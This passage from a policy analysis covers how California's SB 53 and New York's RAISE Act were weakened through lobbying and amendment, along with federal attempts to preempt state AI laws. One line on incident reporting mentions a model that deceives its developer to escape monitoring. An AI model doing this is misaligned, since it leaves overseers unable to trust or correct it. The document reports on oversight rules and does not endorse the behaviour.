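| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors, advisers and board members who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Associations objected to treating contractors as employees |
| Assessments of risks from a company's internal use of its models | Published | Confidential summaries for the state | Associations wanted less detailed disclosure |
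| Power to change which companies the law covers | Attorney General | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Associations opposed the Attorney General's power |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Associations wanted narrower definitions of incidents |

The final law lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation but raised the possible fine for minor violations. In the July version, the $10 million fine applied only to a company that had already knowingly broken the law in a way that endangered life, and then did so again. A company that unknowingly published a document late would have risked at most $10,000, and nothing for a first offence if it corrected the mistake within 30 days. The final law has no such grace period, and any violation can be fined up to the $1 million limit, depending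 on its severity. That limit is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company with the main duties.

The cuts to incident reporting probably matter more for safety. The July version of the bill would have required developers to tell the state about any theft of a model's weights, and about any model that reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time. The final law requires them to report a theft only once someone has died or been injured, and doesn't require them to report crossing a threshold. The state can still learn from these reports, but they will often come too late to serve as a warning.

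The two rounds of cuts also made each other worse. After the first round removed the audits, Transformer observed that enforcement would depend on whistleblowers and incident reports. A few days later, the floor amendments reduced the number of people with whistleblower protection. The committee pointed out that the bill no longer protected outside testers and auditors.

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, compared SB 53 with whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways and found that it protected fewer people in fewer situations. Employees with qualifying jobs may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk before anything happens, as well as violations of the law itself, so the outlet overstated its case when it concluded that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred. But someone who discovers a serious danger short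 of a catastrophe gets no new protection unless the company has also broken the law.

### Which cuts have a known author

The best evidence comes from the trade associations' letters. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce took an "oppose unless amended" position. It objected to the Attorney General's power to redefine which companies the law covered, and called the bill's overlapping definitions of risk confusing. It asked legislators to exclude publicly available information, federal operations and harms to which a model had not materially contributed, and to count developers' existing "model cards", the documents they publish with new models, as transparency reports. The final law met each of these requests, at least in part. This doesn't prove that the requests caused the changes, but so many close matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

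The final law excludes contractors altogether, which goes further than the coalition had asked in its letter. The coalition said it was worried that calling contractors "employees" could cause legal disputes about their status, and suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity, but did not name the companies. Anthropic had asked Wiener to leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules in SB 1047, but the published letters do not connect Anthropic with the change in 2025.

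Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for removing the audits. When the coalition wrote its July letter, the bill did not yet include the audits, and by the time it wrote again in September, they were gone. The audits may have had many opponents in between. Some commenters on the working group's draft had doubted that there were enough qualified auditors, but the 2030 start date already addressed much of that concern.

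Cost is another possible explanation, since the bill lost its audit requirement in the committee that reviews spending. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year and eight staff for its work under the bill. But removing the audits would probably have saved the state little, because developers would have had to hire the auditors themselves.

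The higher revenue threshold is equally hard to trace. The coalition had complained that a test based on company size would miss dangerous models from small developers, and raising the threshold made that problem worse. The change fits OpenAI's request for lighter rules on smaller developers and similar complaints from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, but neither had proposed $500 million.

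Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and a spokesperson later declined to say who had been involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, which the law allows it to withhold. Wiener's staff confirmed that he had held talks with TechNet, a technology trade association, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". In a headline, Politico described the September amendments as having "apparent input from OpenAI" and others.

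Newsom may have asked for some of the cuts. When he signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, also said that her group had worked with the governor. Neither said which provisions they had discussed. Because Newsom could veto the bill, he did not need to request changes in a public letter, which could explain why some of the largest cuts have no publicly known source.

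### The trade associations' case

The associations disagreed about whether any version of the bill was acceptable. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright in July. By September the Business Software Alliance, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation had joined them. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, kept their position of "oppose unless amended".

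The Chamber of Progress argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, that developers would have to plan for speculative misuse, and that public reports would help competitors and attackers. Two of its other objections were clearly weak. It criticised a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which Wiener had already replaced with one based on the number of operations. It also warned about the burden on startups, but very few could afford to train a model above the new threshold.

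The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce made a more careful case. In September it wrote jointly with CCIA and TechNet that the bill still made four main mistakes:

- It exempted smaller developers from the main duties, although DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build a powerful model.
- It did not make clear that a developer is not responsible for a model after an unrelated company has substantially changed it.
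- It endangered trade secrets and security by requiring frequent risk summaries and public explanations of anything a company blacked out.
- It allowed a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, with no chance to correct the mistake first.

The complaint about modified models was a strong one for companies that publish their weights, as it had been in 2024. The complaint about fines was also strong, since the July version had included a grace period. The security argument was weaker, because developers could remove anything from their public documents that would endanger their cybersecurity. In July the coalition had compared the bill to making a bank publish the location of its cameras. The coalition also objected that 15 days might be too short to investigate an incident, but the final law lets a developer correct its report later.

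The argument about small developers was awkward for Wiener because the working group agreed with it. But accepting it would have brought startups under the main duties, and startups and their investors had been among the loudest opponents of SB 1047. The associations also cited the working group selectively. They asked Wiener to follow its advice on company size and security, but the group had also recommended third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection for contractors.

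The amendments did not win over any of the main associations. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest text, but KQED still counted the Chamber and TechNet among the opponents when Newsom signed the bill. Their tone had softened since 2024, when the Chamber's coalition called SB 1047 beyond repair. The coalition described SB 53 as a bill that Wiener could fix.

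### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI did not register a position. Instead, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), sent Newsom a letter on 11 August, while the audits were still in the bill. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, he did not name SB 53, but asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if it signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU code, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models for national security risks.

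Lehane argued that overlapping rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them. He compared the danger to that of the California Environmental Quality Act, which many people blame for slowing construction in the state. He also argued that federal agencies could run tests that a state could not, because some require secret information.

He was probably right about the tests, but SB 53 did not ask California to test models. The EU code is stricter than SB 53 in some ways, notably on outside evaluation, but it requires companies to publish much less. Under OpenAI's proposal, Californians could therefore have lost the public documents that were the main point of the bill. Lehane also proposed that California recognise companies "when they sign", without saying what would happen if they later broke their commitments.

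Former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that the company wanted consistent rules. He pointed out that it had never set out coherent principles for federal AI regulation, and suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down", as Transformer reported. In a private post on X, an OpenAI employee also expressed concern about the company's public messages.

OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted. Under the July version of the bill, complying with other rules did not count as compliance in California. The final law allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to recognise federal laws, regulations or guidance on catastrophic risk that are at least as strict as SB 53. It does not recognise the EU code or a private agreement with a federal agency. Legislators added this provision after Lehane's letter, which is the clearest sign that the letter may have influenced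 the text.

### What the other large developers said

Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI did not register positions either. Transformer reported that the industry was complaining mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public. According to the San Francisco Public Press, Wiener had written to several AI companies in the summer asking for suggestions, so they had a private way to influence the bill.

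The associations may have spoken for some of these companies, but they did not name the members behind each request. Their July letter included a section on "areas of competing viewpoints in industry", where they warned legislators not to give some companies a competitive advantage. The members evidently disagreed about parts of the bill, so Google and Microsoft may not have supported everything in the letters.

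After Newsom signed the bill, Meta told KQED that it supported "balanced AI regulation" and called the law "a positive step in that direction". This was a striking change from its campaign against SB 1047 and its refusal to sign the EU code, but praising a law already in place carried little risk. A month earlier, Meta had launched its own super PAC for California elections.

Google and Microsoft made no comparable public statement on the bill. Anthropic named both, along with OpenAI, as companies that already had similar safety practices, but having those practices does not show that they wanted a law. The lack of a statement from xAI is the most surprising, because Elon Musk had publicly supported the much stricter SB 1047.

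### The sponsors and their allies

The three sponsors, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, presented the bill as applying the working group's report and stressed that it would require little beyond what large developers already did voluntarily. This helped them defend the bill but made it harder to insist on new duties such as audits.

Encode accepted part of the industry's case on whistleblowers. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that Encode took developers' concerns about trade secrets seriously. Other supporters were less satisfied. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the narrower definition "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said the law would be "nowhere near good enough" if California never passed another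 AI safety law. Both groups were still listed as supporters in September.

Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed him while the bill was pending and demanded his private messages with legislators. OpenAI issued the subpoena in its court case with Musk and said it wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had supported Musk's side. Calvin called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidating critics. Encode kept campaigning for the bill, and there is no sign that the subpoena affected the amendments.

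Unions gave the bill support from outside the AI safety movement. The service workers' union SEIU California and a council of ironworkers backed it by July, and the California Federation of Labor Unions had joined them by September. The bill reserved three of the 14 seats on the CalCompute group for labour organisations, so unions stood to gain some influence over how the state would build and staff the cluster. The University of California, the preferred home for CalCompute, also supported the bill. The published analyses do not quote any union on the audits or on the loss of protection for contractors, so the unions probably helped Wiener more by broadening his coalition than by shaping the rules for developers.

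### Anthropic's case for the bill

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the final amendments. It said federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Congress agreed on them. Its main argument was that a developer that spends time and money on safety may fall behind one that does not, so every company has a growing reason to do less as models become more powerful. Requiring all large developers to disclose their practices reduces the disadvantage to careful companies.

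The argument is sound for disclosure but weaker for safety, because a developer may lower the standards in its own framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Competitors and the public would see the change, which might discourage developers from making it, but the state could not forbid it. In 2024, Anthropic had raised almost the same objection to rules based only on transparency.

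Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the bill. It already published a safety framework and detailed reports on its models, so the law would require little new work from it and would hold its competitors to similar duties. This does not make its argument wrong. The bill places its main duties only on companies with high revenue, so it is a poor example of a large company using regulation to keep out small ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" doing so. He also said that SB 53 could go further and that the tests in SB 1047 might have become outdated too quickly.

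Anthropic's endorsement suggested three improvements to the law but did not ask legislators to restore the audits. It warned that the threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards and regulators to be able to update the rules. Legislators had just done the opposite on the last two points, by requiring less detail and removing the Attorney General's power to revise the bill's scope.

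### Whether the endorsement changed the outcome

The bill had enough support to pass the legislature without Anthropic's endorsement. No Assembly committee had cast more than one vote against it before 8 September, and the privacy committee cast only one on 11 September. The bill passed the Assembly with 59 votes, 18 more than it needed, and the Senate with eight more than it needed. Both totals were large enough to override a veto, if legislators had been willing to do so. The main associations continued to oppose the bill after the endorsement.

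Newsom was the most useful person for Anthropic to influence. On the day of the endorsement, KQED suggested that it might help convince him. That was plausible, since he could now point to a successful San Francisco company that considered the bill workable. But he also had reasons to avoid a fight with the industry. Jim Steyer, founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told the Sacramento Bee that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry".

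But there is no direct evidence that Anthropic's endorsement changed Newsom's mind. In a signing statement quoted by KQED, he said that the law balanced protecting communities with letting the industry grow. He had already commissioned the report on which Wiener based the bill, and Wiener's thanks suggest that the governor's office had helped to shape the text. Before Anthropic endorsed the bill, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and a critic of SB 1047, guessed that it had about a 75 percent chance of becoming law in September. The decision still seemed open to some people after the endorsement, and MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) predicted a replay of the debate over SB 1047.

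Anthropic may have had more influence through its earlier work on the bill than through its endorsement. Its transparency proposal supplied the first revenue threshold, and its staff advised Wiener's office before the company took a public position. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said after the signing that the company had worked with Wiener "to help bring industry to the table". If that work helped produce a text that Newsom would accept, Anthropic affected the outcome before its 8 September endorsement, which mainly made its support visible.

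Anthropic's support alone is also unlikely to have persuaded Newsom to sign SB 53, since he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after Anthropic told him that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's support was firmer in 2025, but the bill was also much weaker, and Google, Meta and OpenAI did not publicly urge him to veto it. The cuts gave those companies less reason to object, and the absence of public calls from them for a veto probably made it easier for Newsom to sign.

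## New York's RAISE Act and its rewriting on the California model

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than SB 53, three and a half months before Newsom signed California's law. Both houses approved it on 12 June 2025, the Senate almost unanimously, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Its lead sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and state Senator Andrew Gounardes, were Democrats, but the bill had support from both parties. Hochul did not act on it until December, when she proposed replacing it with a near copy of SB 53.

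### The bill that passed in June

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed by both houses, defined a "large developer" by its spending on computing power, regardless of revenue. The company had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. This definition would have covered a well-funded company with nothing yet to sell. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave Ilya Sutskever's startup, Safe Superintelligence, as a likely example.

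Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer would have had to:

- write a safety and security protocol with reasonable protections that would reduce the risk of "critical harm" if they worked
- publish the protocol, with redactions, and show the state an almost complete copy on request
- keep records of its tests that were detailed enough for an outsider to repeat them
- put appropriate safeguards in place.

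The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban did not depend on the developer's judgment, although MultiState described it as applying to models that the developer had found too dangerous. The state's attorney general could have argued in court that a model was too dangerous to release even if it had passed the developer's tests.

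Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person. When a person misused a model, the developer was responsible only if it had contributed substantially to the harm and could have foreseen and prevented it.

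Developers would have had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Even if nobody was hurt, the theft of a model's weights or the failure of an important safeguard would have counted as an incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sought court orders and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

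Before the June vote, the sponsors had already given up two important provisions of an earlier draft, which the New York State Senate published. One required a third-party audit every year, and the other protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Bores said existing labour law already covered most or all of what the whistleblower section did. California's legislators cut audits from SB 53 eleven weeks after the June vote, so neither bill required them when it reached a governor.

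### Six months to bargain

New York's governor has unusual control over when to decide on a bill. The state constitution allows ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, or 30 days once the legislature has adjourned. But the period starts only when the legislature delivers the bill, and by custom legislators wait until the governor asks for it. In an example from MultiState, legislators passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023, but Hochul did not ask for the bill until 22 December, and then vetoed it.

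The governor can also negotiate changes to a bill, known as chapter amendments, which legislators promise to pass in a second bill in return for her signature. No law requires them to keep the promise, but no legislature has broken one. Hochul has changed about one in seven bills this way, more than any of her predecessors.

This arrangement put supporters of the RAISE Act in a weaker position than supporters of SB 53. Newsom had to accept or reject the text that California's legislature sent him, so anyone who wanted changes had to get them before the final votes. In New York, lobbyists could lose the votes in both chambers by a wide margin and still have six months to persuade Governor Hochul to change the bill. The near-unanimous votes therefore protected the bill less than they seemed to, although legislators could still threaten to reject her changes.

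Governor Hochul waited almost as long as she could to request the RAISE Act from the legislature. At midday on 9 December, it was one of only five bills she had not yet requested, according to the LessWrong forum post *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*. The legislature delivered it to her that day.

California's SB 53 changed the bargaining over the RAISE Act by making it safer for another Democratic governor to sign an AI safety law and by giving the RAISE Act's opponents something more modest than a veto to ask for. In October, people close to the negotiations told Transformer that a veto had become unlikely, especially now that Newsom had signed SB 53, but they worried that Hochul would weaken the bill.

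### Who lobbied and what they spent

Investors led the public campaign against the bill. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which had both fought SB 1047, backed an effort to persuade Hochul to veto it. Much of the disclosed money came from the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports. The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities that promotes open-source AI, also bought advertisements in the month before Hochul signed the bill. The sums below come from Transformer and from Field's *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (2025).

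| Group | Disclosed amount in 2025 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| American Innovators Network | More than $250,000 | Contracts with lobbying firms in New York |
| American Innovators Network | Almost $60,000 | Google advertisements about the RAISE Act, shown more than 6 million times |
| American Innovators Network | $57,000 to almost $70,000 | Facebook advertisements, some about the RAISE Act, shown about 2 million times |
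| AI Alliance | Probably $17,000 to $25,000 | Advertisements against the RAISE Act that may have reached over 2 million people |

These sums come to roughly $400,000, and the lobbying contracts covered other bills too. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors claimed that their opponents had spent "millions", but gave no breakdown. They may have been counting large companies' own lobbyists. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act. This spending shows that the two companies cared about the bill, but not which changes they wanted.

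The trade associations opposed the bill more openly. In the week after the vote, Hedger (2025) told Hochul on behalf of NetChoice, in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, that the bill would add to a patchwork of state laws and put liability on the wrong people. CCIA (2025) said that it would hold developers responsible for other people's misuse and remove legal protections they relied on to manage that risk. The complaint about legal protections seems to have been out of date. The earlier draft had cancelled contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, but the version that passed did not.

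Local technology groups worried about the state's reputation. In May, New York venture capitalists sent legislative leaders a letter, which Empire Report published in *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). In June, Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology industry, said the RAISE Act and several other bills would "squander" New York's position in AI (Tech:NYC (2025)).

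The American Innovators Network argued in *PROTECT NEW YORK'S TECH ECONOMY* that the bill would burden startups and hand the market to established companies. This was the weakest of the main objections, because the bill would not have applied to a startup until it had spent more than $100 million on computing power. As with SB 1047, investors had better reason to worry about the effect on open models.

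Bores said he had given the top AI companies a draft a year before the final negotiations and another in December 2024. He told Transformer that some groups had responded in detail, but that California venture capital firms had declined to suggest changes and later paid for the campaign against the bill.

### Anthropic and OpenAI before and after the signature

Anthropic was one of the companies that gave feedback, but it did not endorse the bill. In June 2025 its head of policy, Jack Clark, publicly set out the company's concerns. He thought some definitions were too broad and that the 72-hour deadline would lead companies to report unimportant events. He also objected that developers might get no chance to fix a deficient safety plan and could face fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations. He thought this was a real risk for smaller companies.

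Bores replied that the bill applied only to companies with more than $100 million to spend on training, and that courts usually reserve the largest fines for severe violations. He noted that financial companies already had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and that a short first report would be enough.

Bores was right that few small companies could have come under the bill. Clark was right that the $10 million maximum fine applied to paperwork violations as well as dangerous releases, and that there was no grace period, although the size of a fine depended on how serious the violation was. His complaint about incidents was only partly fair. The list of incidents included any "unauthorized use" of a model, but an event counted only if it also showed an increased risk of critical harm.

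OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigned against Bores. The company itself welcomed the outcome. After Hochul signed the bill, Chris Lehane told *The New York Times* that OpenAI still preferred a national standard, but that having similar laws in New York and California was "a big step in the right direction". Anthropic also expressed support, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Tech:NYC (2025), which had warned in June that the bill would damage the state, thanked Hochul for bringing it largely into line with California's law.

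These statements are about the agreed rewrite, not the bill that legislators had passed. The rewrite addressed several of Clark's complaints by lowering the fines and narrowing the definition of an incident. It did not extend the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had also opposed in SB 1047, or add a chance to correct mistakes. The company's support suggests that neither objection had been decisive.

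### Hochul's proposal to copy SB 53

In the week of 9 December, Hochul sent legislators a version of the bill that replaced the whole text with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) in City & State, which obtained a draft. The proposal removed the ban on unsafe releases, swapped the spending threshold for California's revenue test, extended the reporting deadline to 15 days and reduced the maximum fine to $1 million.

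Hochul's stated reason, in her approval message, was that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted by Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. Her criticism had some basis, since the bill relied on words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate". Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read them. California's list of topics for a safety framework is easier to check. But Hochul could have clarified the safety standard instead of proposing to remove it.

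Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul's proposal also went further than the local industry had asked. Sources told Lapowsky that Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, but that Hochul did not keep it. One source saw little difference between the proposal and a veto. The large developers already had to meet the same requirements in California, so an exact copy of that state's law would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish violations too.

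Campaign fundraising is one possible explanation for Hochul's choice. Dayen, of *The American Prospect*, reported that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026. But Bores had also held one, which raised $250,000 for her campaign. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions.

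One person who had read the proposal told Lapowsky that the super PAC had probably "scared" Hochul. Leading the Future released its first advertisement against Bores that same week, too late to have influenced the draft much, although its plan to target him was public by November. The source was guessing, and a simpler explanation is that copying SB 53 let Hochul sign an AI safety law that the industry had already come to tolerate.

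### What legislators won back

Legislative leaders rejected a straight copy of California's law, and City & State reported that a veto looked likely unless Hochul compromised. She did, and signed the bill on 19 December. The table compares the version the legislature passed, her proposal and the final law.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal in December 2025 | Final law, as amended in March 2026 |
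|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of unsafe models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
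| Detail in safety plans | Protections that would reduce the risk, with tests described in detail | The developer's general approach | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each risk |
| Oversight office | None; reports go to the attorney general and the homeland security division | No new office reported | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

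Legislators had some bargaining power because Hochul could not rewrite the bill without their votes. Without a deal, she would have had to sign a bill she disliked or veto one that nearly every senator had supported. A veto would also have come just after President Trump's executive order of 11 December against state AI laws. In announcing the deal, Hochul wrote that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". That argument would have been hard to make after a veto, so the order may have strengthened the legislators' position even though it was meant to discourage them.

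The shorter deadline was a loss for the industry, and Berman and Oberfield report "strong efforts" to extend it to 15 days. But the final law restored the original bill's 72-hour deadline without most of its scope. It uses California's narrower definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer generally has to report only after someone has been hurt. The main exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Neither state requires a company to report the theft of its model weights if it discovers the theft before anyone has used them to cause injury.

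The change from "approach" to "handle" is harder to assess. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) counted it among the legislators' gains, along with the words "in detail". Under California's wording, a company might satisfy the law with a general description of its thinking. New York's wording gives the attorney general a better argument that such a description is inadequate, but the company still decides how safe a model must be.

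Critics of the revenue test also complained that it would exempt Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The original bill counted a smaller model as a frontier model if a developer had spent more than $5 million training it on a larger model's output, a technique called knowledge distillation. One of Lapowsky's sources said that removing this provision "let China off the hook". That overstates the loss, because the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A company that had made one cheap copy would have been exempt anyway. The test matters more for rich companies with little revenue, which must still publish basic information about a new model and report incidents but do not need a safety framework.

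### The amendments of March 2026

Legislators introduced the promised amendments on 6 January 2026 and completed passage on 11 March, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending act, published by the New York State Senate, repealed and replaced the original text and postponed the law's start to 1 January 2027.

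Law firms' summaries of the changes do not fully agree. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists third-party audits and whistleblower protection among the provisions that the amendments removed. Legislators had dropped both before the June vote, so the bill that Hochul signed in December contained neither. The list therefore wrongly attributes to the governor two concessions that legislators made.

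Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists three changes: the revenue test, the lower fines and the later start. It omits the removal of the release ban, which Cooley correctly includes, and describes the core transparency requirements as "largely intact". It also calls the two states' safety frameworks identical, although New York's text includes the stronger wording its sponsors negotiated.

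The amendments weakened enforcement in ways beyond the size of the fines. The original bill let the attorney general seek a court order requiring a company to do something or stop doing it. The new penalty section lists only fines, and only for large frontier developers. A company can still break the law by releasing a model in violation of its own framework, but the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, as in California.

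New York has no special protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, while California's SB 53 protects at least some employees. This weakens Gounardes's claim that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". The gap may matter little in practice, since most of the large developers are based in California, and it may matter even less if Bores is right about New York's labour law.

The new oversight office is probably the most important addition. Large frontier developers must register with it every two years, name their main owners and pay a proportional share of its costs. Those that don't register can be fined $1,000 a day. Both developers and members of the public can report incidents to the office. From 2028, the office must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the law.

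The office can also make rules, including new requirements for companies to report or publish information. Cooley points out that California's law gives its emergency services agency no comparable power. This power could matter more to an incremental strategy than a higher fine, because the state can require more information without passing another bill. But it covers transparency much more clearly than safety standards, so a rule that banned a release would have little support in the text.

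### Did California's compromise become the limit?

The sponsors had always wanted SB 53 to be a floor. One of Lapowsky's sources feared that under Hochul's proposal it would "suddenly become the ceiling". Some in the industry openly hoped for something similar. Julie Samuels, the head of Tech:NYC, told City & State that if New York adopted a framework like California's, "we've just created a national standard". The industry's main associations had asked for a veto in June, but by December the industry was asking for California's law instead, which was easier for a Democratic governor to grant.

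After the deal, Bores argued that New York had shown SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety", but "merely a first step". The final law supports him on several points. It requires faster reporting, allows penalties three times as high for repeat violations, and lets a dedicated office add disclosure rules. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted these terms without threatening to leave New York or calling for a veto, so SB 53 was not the exact limit of what the industry would accept.

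The provisions that legislators failed to win back are evidence against his view. Hochul did not accept the release ban, which was the only part of the bill that would have let the state overrule a company's judgment about whether a model was safe, or the broader incident reports, which were the best source of early warnings. Berman and Oberfield concluded that the law "does not advance substantively further" than SB 53. That is too harsh about the new office but fair about developers' duties. In December 2025, California's compromise set the limit on how far New York could restrict developers' decisions, but New York could still supervise their disclosures more closely than California did.

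It is less clear that the industry set this limit. The associations opposed the bill, but only Hochul could impose the California text, and she went beyond what Tech:NYC had reportedly requested. The companies' final statements came after the bargain, when they had little to lose by praising it. They do not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have fought a law that kept the release ban, or whether Hochul gave up the ban to avoid a fight that might not have happened.

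The limit had begun to change by the autumn of 2026, before the law took effect. In September, Hochul announced the oversight office's first full-time hire and said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) noted that she was again following California. The office opened registration on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

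A proposed successor, RAISE Act 2.0, would go well past SB 53. It would give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models and might let the state limit the computing power they use, according to Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*. It would also require independent audits by state-licensed auditors. Bores and Gounardes had given up a similar outside check before the first bill reached a vote. If the new bill passes, Hochul will again be able to demand changes before she signs it.

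## The attempts in Washington to override state AI laws

Industry associations that fight AI bills state by state can win in one state and still face new bills in others. The trade group CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill in Connecticut, at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but Lamont signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An act of Congress could override existing state AI laws and prevent new ones.

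Passing a law in Congress is harder, however. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach a final vote, and neither party has had that many. Opponents of state rules therefore first tried to attach preemption to larger bills that Congress was likely to pass. When that failed, Trump issued an executive order. In 2026, members of both parties began negotiating what developers would have to accept in return for preemption.

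| Attempt | State laws affected | What developers would give in return | Outcome or latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May to July 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI, for ten years | Nothing | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Defence bill, November 2025 | State AI laws, with no agreed text | Nothing agreed | Congress left it out |
| Executive Order 14365, 11 December 2025 | Laws that the administration considers onerous | Nothing | No sign of enforcement by June 2026 |
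| White House framework, 20 March 2026 | Rules on AI development and undue burdens on AI use | Mainly child protection | Recommendations to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, 4 June 2026 | Laws on the development of models, for three years | Safety frameworks, audits and whistleblower protection | The sponsors replaced it with the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July 2026 | Rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders | In committee; since November, the sponsors' plan spares stronger state laws |
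| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with no published details | A duty of care and a federal power to block releases | Under negotiation in September |

### The arguments for one national rule

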